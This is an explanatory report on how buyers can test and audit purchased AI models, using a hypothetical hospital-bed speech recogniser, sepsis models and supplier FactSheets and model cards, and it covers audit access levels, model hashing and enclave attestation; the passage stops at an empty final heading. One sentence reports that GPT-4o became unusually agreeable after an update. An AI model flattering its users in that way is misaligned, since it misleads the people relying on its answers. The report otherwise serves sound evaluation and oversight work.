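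Running all six models, including a separate set of tests on whether they would write scams, cost under $2.50, not counting people's time. An expert in Nigerian financial security reviewed every label, and the team made 24 corrections. Uduimoh and colleagues say this review mattered most for the legitimate messages, because real banks routinely send messages that look odd to anyone who doesn't know them. A supplier abroad would have struggled to label this test correctly even if it had thought of running it.

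### An acceptance test, step by step

An acceptance test is the test a buyer runs to decide whether a model is good enough for its product. A test for the hospital bed might go as follows.

The bed maker needs recordings from the kinds of patients and wards it will sell to, in Austria as well as Germany. It would have to ask patients to read commands aloud. It can't run Befehl silently, the method Mass General Brigham used, because patients will stop giving commands if the bed doesn't move. It would also have to record ordinary ward conversation separately to check that Befehl returns "unknown".

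When patients read commands from a script, the script supplies the labels, and someone only has to check that the patients read it correctly. Where labels call for judgement, as with the bank messages, two people should label each input independently and a third should settle disagreements. Uduimoh and colleagues instead had their expert review existing labels, and they acknowledge that this doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

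To test with the noise expected on site, the bed maker can record alarms and televisions through the headboard microphone, then mix them into the quiet recordings at the loudness it measured on the wards. It should also record some commands in real noise, because people raise their voices to be heard over it.

Before anyone sees a result, the bed maker should write down the minimum share of correct commands and the maximum number of unwanted movements per day that it will accept. It also has to define what counts as correct, including whether a command counts if the patient had to say it twice. The sepsis studies show how much such choices can change a result.

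The buyer should test the exact model that will go into the bed, after any compression, with the same microphone and settings. For a language model, the settings include the instructions, which changed Qwen's false alarm rate by more than 50 points.

The bed maker should repeat its test whenever the model is updated or the bed changes, for example if it switches to a cheaper microphone. If it keeps its recordings, it can run each new version of the model on the same clips and see which answers changed. It should not share the clips with the supplier, who might train on them, or use them for its own tuning. Mass General Brigham separated its training and test data by year, training its model on patients from 2023 and testing it on patients from 2024.

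### How many cases the test needs

To estimate a share of correct answers, the buyer can work out the number of labelled cases from

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share it expects the model to get right, d is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. Suppose the bed maker expects Befehl to get 85% of commands right on a noisy ward and wants a margin of 3 percentage points:

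n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 545

If Befehl then gets 85% of the 545 commands right, its true accuracy is probably between 82% and 88%. That is enough to show that it meets a target of 82%, but not one of 85%. A buyer should therefore require a score somewhat above the target accuracy, or test more commands. Halving the margin of error to 1.5 points would take about 2,180 commands.

The formula assumes one command per patient. If each patient reads five, and results for the same patient have a correlation of, say, 0.1, the bed maker needs about 760 recordings from just over 150 patients. That may still be quicker than recording one command per patient, because finding another patient takes much longer than recording another command. Models that output a risk score need a different calculation, and Dutta and colleagues used one designed for clinical prediction models.

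Rare conditions require a much larger random sample. If one command in fifty comes through an oxygen mask, a random sample of 545 contains about 11 of them, far too few to measure accuracy on masked commands. To get 545 masked commands by random sampling, the bed maker would have to collect more than 27,000 recordings. It would do better to seek out patients with masks, report their results separately, and give them their true weight of 2% in the overall figure. The separate result is essential because if Befehl got 60% of the masked commands right and 85.5% of the others, its overall accuracy would still be 85%.

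Sometimes a buyer can't seek out the rare cases because nobody knows in advance which patients they will be. Researchers in New York tested a sepsis model that Epic offers its customers on 166,943 children's emergency visits, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. They found 189 cases of sepsis, of which the model had caught 36%. Even with that many visits, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 43%. Epic answered that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's, and that each organisation validates the model for its own patients, but an ordinary children's clinic would need many years to see 189 cases.

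### Small buyers and repeated work

One objection is that small buyers have neither the data nor the skill to run their own tests. Two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If they had tested the model on those cases alone and it had caught 60% of them, the margin of error would have been almost 10 percentage points. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local training, which would take the two hospitals about a year and a half to accumulate.

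Buyers may find it harder to get skilled staff than data. Someone has to notice that a supplier's figure is based on billing codes, or that a test counted patients when it should have counted alerts. According to Fierce Healthcare, two groups of doctors and researchers argued in an editorial on the 2021 study that health systems should employ data scientists to do this. They also expected that some hospitals would be unable to validate more complex models locally, in which case developers would have to publish fuller results or supply code and data on request.

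Buyers can reduce the work of testing by sharing methods and materials. The four health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study agreed on one method, ran it separately and compared results without exchanging patient data. Uduimoh and colleagues published their classification messages and testing software, so another Nigerian bank can start from those. It should add quite a few alerts of its own, because models may eventually be trained on the published ones. Methods for estimating accuracy without labels might also save small buyers some work, though they carry their own risks.

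Sharing also helps answer the objection that every buyer repeats the same work. Some of the repetition is wasteful, and the supplier could prevent it by publishing its own results for common disturbances such as microphone hiss. But forty hospitals that each look for the right alert threshold are doing different work, since the right threshold was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A sensible division would leave the common disturbances to the supplier and the site-specific ones to the buyer, which would require the supplier to do more than provide access and a list of limits.

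### Buying with a test in mind

A buyer has the most influence before it signs. In May 2025, the standards body IEEE published IEEE 3119-2025, *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems* (IEEE, 2025). It covers defining the problem, inviting offers, evaluating the vendor and its product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. The standard is intended for government bodies, but a private company could follow the same steps. The bed maker's acceptance test belongs in the evaluation stage, and its repeat tests belong in the monitoring stage. The standard covers every kind of AI, so it can't supply the ward noise or the pass mark, and the buyer still has to specify both.

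The contract then has to make the tests possible. The EU AI Act may oblige suppliers to give some access for high-risk systems, but the parties have to settle what that access consists of. The bed maker should ask for these terms:

- It can test the exact version it will deploy before it commits to buying, and it receives the model's scores as well as its final answers.
- It may show the results to hospitals, regulators and other buyers. Wong, Otles and colleagues complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", and a gagging clause would add to it.
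- The supplier announces updates in advance and keeps the old version running until the bed maker has tested the new one.
- The supplier may not train on the test recordings.
- If the model falls below the agreed pass mark, the bed maker can cancel without penalty.

A large supplier may refuse most of this to a small customer, but an honest one could accept the last two terms with little difficulty. A refusal to allow any testing before purchase would be a reason to consider other suppliers. The bed maker should also run the test before it designs the headboard around Befehl, because after that it will want the model to pass almost as much as the supplier does.

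## The case for checks by an independent party

Every buyer that tests Befehl 2.1 for use on noisy wards needs patients, recordings and somebody who understands the statistics. An independent party, such as a testing laboratory or a specialist auditor, could do most of that work once and share the result with all the buyers. It would also have less reason than the supplier to want a good figure. Under a confidentiality agreement, the supplier might show one auditor the training data and failed tests that it would not show to every customer. Schnurr's trusted body for sensitive material is based on the same idea.

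Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies in other industries routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. They argue that publishing more documents can't replace independent checks for the most advanced AI, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret.

An outside check can show the bed maker which recognisers are worth testing. It doesn't replace the bed maker's own acceptance test, since the auditor won't know where the company plans to put the microphone.

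### What a robustness audit should cover

A test shows how a model behaved under certain conditions, while an auditor judges whether the evidence as a whole supports a claim. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from the 74 papers they reviewed. In July and August 2026, they asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and they added a 44th in response to comments. Four of the requirements matter most to a company that buys its model.

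The auditor has to state which claim the audit checks, which parts of the system it covers, which disturbances it tests, and what it leaves out and why. For Befehl, the auditor should say whether they tested the recogniser alone or the finished bed with its microphone. If they tested only with alarms and televisions, their report can't support a claim about Austrian speakers.

An access policy has to specify what the auditor may inspect, for how long, and how any restriction on access limits the audit's conclusions. To show that the auditor is independent, the report has to disclose who chose and paid them, and whether they helped develop the system.

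The 44th requirement, on components from other companies, would apply if the bed maker commissioned an audit of the whole bed, including Befehl. The auditor would have to identify such components, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the bed, and explain how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. An honest report might give the share of commands that the bed carried out in a test with 150 patients, then add that the auditor saw neither Befehl's training data nor its supplier's test results, and so can't vouch for how the bed performs in conditions outside the test.

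The survey is only weak evidence that these requirements are the right ones. Respondents agreed with them in 81% of ratings, but few people would object to checking data quality or documenting risks. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience assessing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 had taken part in robustness audits or assessments. For independent review, 97 respondents agreed, one more than it needed to count as "strongly supported". Nobody rated the 44th requirement, because it was added after the survey.

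More importantly, nobody has tried the 44 requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether they help auditors find more problems or help two auditors reach the same conclusion about the same model. Deloitte, which sells auditing services, provided some of the funding but had no role in the study's design or analysis. A buyer can use the requirements to spot gaps in an audit report, but a report that covers all of them could still be poor.

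### Queries, internals and records

What an auditor can establish depends on what the supplier lets it see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several types of access. Applied to Befehl, the main ones would work like this:

| Access | What the auditor could do | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Play ward recordings to Befehl and count the correct answers | Why it fails, and whether it trained on the same recordings |
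| The model's internals ("white-box") | Trace errors to parts of the network, search efficiently for inputs that break it, and retrain it | How the supplier chose its data, and which test results it kept to itself |
| Documents and test records ("outside-the-box") | Look for Austrians in the training data, and compare the published results with all the results | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

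Casper and colleagues consider queries inadequate for a rigorous audit. Much of their argument for access to a model's internals concerns deliberate attacks and dangerous abilities that the model doesn't normally show, but queries are more useful for testing robustness to noise and distribution shift. An auditor with recordings of 200 Viennese patients can measure Befehl's accuracy on them without knowing anything about the network. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the specific system.

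An auditor who only queries a model learns nothing about conditions they don't think to test, and a supplier that knows the test inputs can tune the model to them. The auditor also can't tell which part of a service produced a result. If the supplier's cloud service removes background noise before the audio reaches Befehl, a good score may be due to the filter. In that case, a buyer that licenses only the recogniser would get a worse product than the one the auditor tested.

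For robustness, the test records are probably the most valuable addition. If they showed that Befehl does badly with oxygen masks, an auditor with the records would know to test it with masks, while one with the network's internals but no records could easily miss the problem. Internals help more with explaining a known failure, and the formal proofs described earlier also depend on them.

Google argued in 2021, when lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is fairly convincing for accuracy in the noise of a hospital ward, but it is not a reason to withhold test records.

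More access could also prevent some disputes over audit methods, which *Access Denied* (2025) attributes largely to audits with little access. For example, Epic and the Michigan researchers measured the sepsis model against different definitions of sepsis. An auditor with Epic's test data could have applied both definitions to the same patients and shown how much of the gap between their results came from the definition.

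Suppliers can provide this access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that run the auditor's analysis on the supplier's own servers, and secure rooms where auditors work on site. An auditor can also develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data. Brundage and colleagues add that the supplier shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for them next time.

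### How much an audit can rule out

Two auditors could both report that they "found no problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. They designed the levels for developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best, and for risks such as misuse and theft as well as unreliable behaviour. Befehl is far outside that group, but the distinctions between the levels still apply.

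| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps and basic failures | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Sloppy testing and cherry-picked results | Problems in records outside the sample | $1 million or more |
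| 3, high | Several years; full internals and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for robustness. If the supplier tried Befehl on five collections of Austrian speech and published only the best result, an auditor at level 1 would probably never find out. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the supplier's internal tests and reads a sample of the logs. Levels 3 and 4 seem excessive for a speech recogniser, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet.

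They also warn that an accurate audit of one system can mislead readers about the supplier's other systems. A supplier might submit the largest version of a recogniser for audit, then sell most of its customers a smaller, cheaper one under the same brand.

Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including the testing company UL Solutions, so they have some stake in the demand for them. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but the levels are useful whoever proposed them.

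### Is it the same model?

An audit result is useful to the bed maker only if the auditor tested the same model that the bed maker receives. If the model arrives as a file, the bed maker can easily check this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one value in the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The auditor prints the hash in its report, and the bed maker compares it with the hash of its own copy.

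A matching hash covers only the hashed files. If the auditor hashed the network's weights but not the program that prepares the audio, the supplier could change that program without changing the hash. The report should therefore give hashes for all the files and list the settings. If the bed maker compresses Befehl to fit a small chip, the hash will no longer match, and it shouldn't, because the auditor never tested the compressed model.

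Hosted models are harder to check because the buyer never receives a file. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a model's public name refers to a combination of weights, instructions, filters, software and hardware, any of which the supplier can change without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable after an update, and OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

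Choosing a model version with a date in its name doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI has attached a "system fingerprint" to some responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account each time. The most stable name, a version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, the most common of which accounted for 18.8% of responses, while GPT-4.1 without a date returned 223 different fingerprints.

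The researchers counted fingerprints, not errors, so this doesn't show that the models' accuracy changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint field means, and some of the changes could reflect a different server with no effect on the answers. But a buyer can't tell harmless changes from important ones, and OpenAI's newer interface omits the field.

A buyer or auditor can also watch for changes to the model without the supplier's help by sending the same inputs at intervals and comparing the answers. Matching answers don't prove that the model is unchanged, and a supplier that recognises the inputs could tune the model to them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the inputs, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret. For Befehl, the inputs should include noisy and Austrian clips, because an update might change the answers to those but not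 to quiet German clips.

### Proof that a stated model produced a stated score

Hardware can provide stronger evidence if the supplier cooperates. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement of what is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when the supplier won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test:

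1. The enclave starts from published software, and the hardware signs a statement that identifies it. The supplier and auditor check this statement before they send anything.
2. The supplier sends the model, and the auditor sends the test program and data. They encrypt everything so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, program and data, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.

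A bed maker could compare the hash in the log with the hash of its own file. For a hosted model, the supplier would run the live service in an enclave too, and each answer would come with evidence of which model produced it.

The prototype tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It was slow, and processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. For a recogniser with 20 commands, even the present cost might be acceptable, because the model is probably small.

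Memory limits also forced the researchers to test a compressed model. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model outside the enclave. Differences in how much text the models could take in may explain part of that gap. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a supplier could then offer the audit as a valid approximation for the full model. That goes too far for robustness, because the proof does not show that the two models cope equally well with noise.

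Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Running the test on several makers' hardware would reduce that dependence, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem by showing mathematically that a particular model produced a result, without revealing the model. According to Schnabl and colleagues, such proofs are orders of magnitude slower, so they are currently impractical for large models.

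### A proven score on the wrong test

None of these methods shows that the test was relevant. If Befehl scored 95% on quiet recordings of Germans, a signed record would prove that score beyond reasonable doubt, but a hospital in Vienna still wouldn't know how well Befehl would work with its own patients. Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish the identity of the tested system from the truth of the claim about it, and their methods address only the identity.

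The auditor hides the test data so that the supplier can't train on it, but this also makes it harder for buyers to judge whether the test is relevant to them. They may have no way to know whether "ward noise" meant a loud alarm or a quiet fan, or whether the labels were correct. The auditor should therefore publish a full description of the data, including the number of speakers, their accents, the noise levels and the microphones, along with a few sample clips that it then removes from the test.

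The audit also gives only one overall result, but a buyer needs separate figures for noise and for Austrian speakers. The auditor could run a separate test for each condition or change the program to release a table of results by condition. The supplier might also arrange ten audits and advertise only the best one. A public log of audits helps only if it includes all ten and buyers check it.

### Cost, payment and results that date

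The estimates by Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain and concern audits of large AI developers. Testing a small recogniser on recorded commands should cost far less. Even so, one bed maker could hardly justify spending $300,000, while 100 buyers could split that cost at $3,000 each. Independent checks therefore make most sense for models with many customers in similar conditions. A supplier with three customers in three industries would do better to help each customer run its own test.

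In practice, the supplier often pays the auditor, which weakens the main reason for using an outsider. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to receive the same fee whatever they find, but acknowledge that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

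Buyers could pay for the audit instead. A group of hospitals might commission a test of five recognisers and publish all the results. They wouldn't need the suppliers' permission if the models were already on sale and the licences allowed testing. But they would probably have to test the models only by querying them, because a supplier has little reason to open its test records to an auditor it didn't choose. If the supplier does pay, the contract should require the auditor to publish the result whatever it is, and to disclose any audit that the supplier cut short.

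Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment result may become misleading within days or weeks as a supplier changes its system. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and configuration, and lapse or go under review after a material change. Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, though one of their respondents cautioned against reassessing after every minor change.

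People don't yet agree on which changes to an AI system are important enough to require a new audit. For Befehl, the auditor could easily rerun its recordings after any change to the weights or the audio processing, as the bed maker would in its own test. The certificate would stand if accuracy stayed above the agreed minimum in every condition. The auditor would have to replace some of the clips from time to time, because a supplier that sees a new score after each adjustment can gradually fit its model to the test without hearing the recordings.

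## Whether suppliers' documents contain results a buyer can use

Most buyers start with whatever the supplier has published. These documents rarely seem to give robustness results along with the test conditions, though the evidence is indirect. The large studies of documentation measure how many documents report performance results of any kind, not how many report results on noisy or unfamiliar inputs. The first number is an upper limit on the second, since a document with no performance results can't contain one for noise.

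### FactSheets for American local governments

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies that want to sell AI to its members to complete a FactSheet adapted from IBM's. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 on a published scale for public-sector transparency.

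Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure. At most, the other 18 FactSheets could have contained a usable robustness result. The true number is probably much lower, because some gave a number without describing the test data, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none reported a result on a public test collection. No answer about performance got the top score of 3. The suppliers were better at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 got the top score for that.

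Kuehnert and colleagues found similar gaps in the answers about robustness and operating conditions. When the form asked about poor conditions, one supplier replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". Another mentioned "edge cases" without defining them. Some suppliers answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. A city can't tell from such a figure how often the reports are wrong.

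The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks under what conditions the supplier tested the system, how it handles outliers, when it performs poorly and what its current performance is. However, the form has separate boxes for performance and for the conditions where the system performs poorly, and no box asks for performance under those conditions. A supplier can write "95% accurate" in one and "noisy audio" in the other without telling the buyer how accurate the system is in noise.

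The sample answers may have made this worse. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of the form, includes a completed example for an audio classifier, adapted from one of IBM's. The "Robustness" entry gives a table of figures for a deliberate attack, but the "Poor Conditions" entry says only that the system can misclassify noisy, low-quality audio. A supplier that followed this example would measure resistance to attackers but give no figure for noise.

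### Three suppliers' answers

The City of San José's *AI Reviews & Inventory* publishes completed FactSheets for systems that the city uses. It began the inventory in January 2023, so some entries may describe older versions. Three of them cover speech, images and text:

| System | Difficult conditions in the FactSheet | Performance figures in the FactSheet |
|---|---|---|
| Wordly, which transcribes and translates live meetings | Very noisy audio or loud music, though the system is "generally quite robust" | Word error rate generally under 10% for most languages and under 5% for the five most common; none for noise |
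| Zabble, which checks photographs of waste bins for fullness and contaminants | Low light, blur, hidden contents or bin edges out of view | None, but links to earlier evaluations |
| Google AutoML Translation, customised for the city's helpline | None documented; the FactSheet infers that unfamiliar topics, such as legal matters, would cause problems | Four translation scores, one for each language pair and direction; none for unfamiliar topics |

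Wordly doesn't say whether its error rates come from clean recordings, so the city can't tell what to expect in a council chamber with a bad microphone. Under "Robustness", it only refers back to the same figures. It describes its intended domain as all human discourse, which excludes nothing and is far more than any test could cover. Wordly uses other companies' models, tests them at least quarterly and switches when a new one does better, but it doesn't say in the FactSheet which models produced the published error rates. Mohammadi and Zarei, by contrast, ask for a new card for every substantially different set of trained weights in a seizure detector.

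Zabble's warnings are more practical. An inspector who reads them will know to avoid photographing bins at dusk. Zabble also tests its models on new images from customers and calculates results separately for each customer and type of bin. Those results would be very useful to a new city because they would show how much accuracy varies between places, but the FactSheet includes none of them. It also notes that the latest report on contaminant detection is unpublished.

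The translation figures are the most useful of the three because the test sentences used vocabulary from the helpline, such as abandoned vehicles and illegal dumping. Scores on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations, ranged from 34 for Vietnamese into English to 74 for English into Vietnamese. Google discourages comparing BLEU scores across languages, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in quality. The city had helped train this model with its own data, so an ordinary customer choosing a model before customising it would not have such figures.

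### Public model cards

Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and describe them in model cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) looked for the cards of 1,000 of the most popular models and found 993. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code. A short card can still contain a good table of results, but many have little room to describe test conditions.

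In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues examined the cards of 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 items on every card. About 74% of the cards gave no details of any evaluation, so only about a quarter could contain a usable robustness result. 96% gave nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% didn't mention unsuitable uses.

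The 74% describes the average card in the sample, which is probably worse than the average card a buyer reads. The sample was the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 such models, but the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, so the other 400 had almost no users. Kadasi and colleagues also found that more popular models tended to have more complete cards.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports a very different result for 100 Hugging Face cards covering a wider range of models. More than 90% covered evaluation measures, and about 60% covered unsuitable uses. The cards often mentioned limitations but seldom discussed them in depth. The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, and how strictly each judged the cards may explain some of the rest.

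A model card with a perfect score on the checklist by Mamirov and colleagues still wouldn't help the maker of the voice-controlled bed much, because the checklist covers resistance to deliberate attacks but not noise or out-of-distribution inputs. They also found 52 different section headings for evaluation, which makes it hard to search many cards for the same result.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models with public weights. All but two had a model card, and 376 had some safety information. The researchers identified the topics each card covered by searching for keywords about risks such as cyberattacks and biased output. A keyword search shows whether a card mentions a topic, but not whether it reports a test.

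Chae and colleagues mainly complain that many warnings are too vague to act on. A developer may write in a model card that the model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how it was tested, which failures occurred or what made them more likely. They are mostly concerned with misuse, but a warning that accuracy "may vary" in noise is also too vague to act on. They also want developers to disclose which other models shaped a new one, for example by generating its training data. Without this information, a buyer might choose a second recogniser as a backup and not realise that both learned from the same source and could share its weaknesses.

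A model's download count barely predicted how many safety terms its card contained. This doesn't contradict Kadasi and colleagues, who measured how complete the whole card was. A buyer can't assume that a popular model has useful safety documentation, even if the rest of its card is good.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

Kadasi and colleagues also state that about 88% of authors overstate their models' performance, but their study doesn't show this, so the figure isn't a reason to distrust model cards.

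About 60% of the 500 cards reported no score. The researchers excluded another 10% that didn't report the measure they needed and about 4% whose models they couldn't run, which appears to leave about 130 models. Almost none of the cards gave details of their test data, so the researchers couldn't repeat the original tests. Instead, they ran the models on three other collections, of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. About 88% of the models scored lower on these collections than on their cards.

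An author who truthfully reported 0.80 on hotel reviews would count as overstating if the model scored 0.70 on tweets. Some of the 500 models were for languages other than English. Kadasi and colleagues cite a German sentiment model as an example of poor generalisation because it ranked 266th on easy tweets, but the tweets were in English. The test also favoured some models, however, because the researchers included the training portions of the three collections, which those models had already learned from.

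The study also tested the models on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in Asian countries. The average score was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the model cards. The two averages may cover different sets of models, since most cards had no score. The people who labelled the comments often disagreed (their agreement score was 0.46, where 1 is perfect), so uncertain labels may account for some of the errors.

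These comparisons are evidence that scores fall on different data, not that authors lied. They also show that outsiders could rarely check a score on a card, because the author hadn't described the test.

### The largest developers

Large developers publish many more results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though changes to many of the indicators may explain part of the fall. Companies generally disclosed tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a buyer can't rule out that some of the answers were in the training data.

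Mamirov and colleagues summarised the main topics in the documents for five leading models of late 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1. The topics included refusals, deliberate attacks, biological and cyber risks, deception and environmental impact, but not noisy or out-of-distribution inputs. The documents may still mention such inputs somewhere, and all five companies have released newer models. But a company that wants a language model to read scanned receipts would probably have to look elsewhere for error rates.

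Overall transparency scores are a poor guide to whether a supplier's documents contain the result a buyer needs. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI, the developer of Grok, among the best companies, with about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. Mamirov's checklist gives a lot of weight to safety topics, and Wan's covers matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. Neither score shows whether a company reports performance in noise.

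*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The settings usually missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained about 17% of them. Some developers may have published the settings in papers whose details never reached the database, so these figures may overstate the gap.

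Buyers also have few independent results to compare with the supplier's. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. In the study's broader count, which covered every combination with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had such differences. The threshold also doesn't account for random variation between tests, so a difference above it doesn't necessarily make a score unreliable.

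### Withheld or never measured

The choice of policy depends on whether suppliers are withholding robustness results or never ran the tests. If results exist, a legal duty to disclose them or a confidentiality agreement could lead suppliers to share them. If not, someone would first have to run the tests.

The interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues give some support to the first explanation. Suppliers feared that competitors could obtain their answers through public-records requests. One said it would leave out its methods because "that's our edge". But the secrets they gave as examples were mostly methods, such as their instructions to a language model or how they had adapted it, and an error rate measured on a noisy ward would not reveal these.

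A robustness result would reveal a weakness, however, and suppliers also treat FactSheets as advertising. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. A company that reports 80% accuracy in noise may look worse than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival's product is less accurate. This seems a more convincing reason to withhold a robustness result than protecting methods.

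Other suppliers said they couldn't answer some questions because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about how it was made. That is a good explanation for missing facts about training data but a weaker one for missing results, since a company can test a model on noisy recordings without knowing what it was trained on. The cost of testing may be the greater obstacle. Eight of the nine interviewees from suppliers worked at companies with no more than 50 people, and such a company may have nobody to run the tests.

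The San José FactSheets suggest that some companies leave out relevant results and others don't have them. Zabble evidently had results for individual customers but didn't include them. Wordly referred to its general error rates, as you would expect if it had no separate figure for noise, though it might have had one and left it out.

Test results missing from a model card are sometimes in another document. Toma and colleagues used a language model to write model cards from the files that came with each model, and found that research papers improved the cards more than any other source. Mamirov and colleagues write that engineers, safety staff and communications staff often work separately, so test results may never reach the person who writes the card. A buyer should therefore look for a paper before concluding that there was no test. This may help less with obscure models, because Toma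 and colleagues studied 48 popular models that already had long cards.

When a supplier's form gives no result for a common disturbance such as background noise, it is hard to say whether the supplier is more likely to have skipped the test or withheld the result. Suppliers have probably never tested most conditions specific to one buyer. A better form could at least separate these cases by requiring a result, "tested but confidential" or "not tested". Some suppliers might answer dishonestly, but if the buyer made the answer part of the contract, a false "not tested" would be riskier for the supplier than an empty box.

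### A thin document can start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that even a weak answer in a FactSheet gives a buyer something to ask about. If a supplier says that performance depends on the use case, a city can describe its own case and ask for results on similar ones. One official recalled a supplier that gave imperfect answers in good faith because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Such a supplier may reveal more in a meeting than in a public registry.

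This is a fair defence of the FactSheet as a first step. San José could ask Zabble for its results by customer. The city can also run its own checks, as it did with LYT, a system that predicts when buses will reach traffic lights. The review includes a warning that LYT will probably do worse if a bus's GPS loses accuracy, but no figure for the effect. City staff rode the buses and compared the predicted arrival times with the real ones.

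But conversations with suppliers require officials who know what to ask, and at least one interviewee didn't want technical detail. They are also slow, since a buyer comparing ten suppliers would need ten conversations to get information that good documents could have provided. Kuehnert and colleagues accept that FactSheets can't support a rigorous technical assessment. They advise the coalition not to certify quality based on FactSheets alone, and expect that governments will also need pilots, tests or independent audits.

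### Evidence that could settle the question

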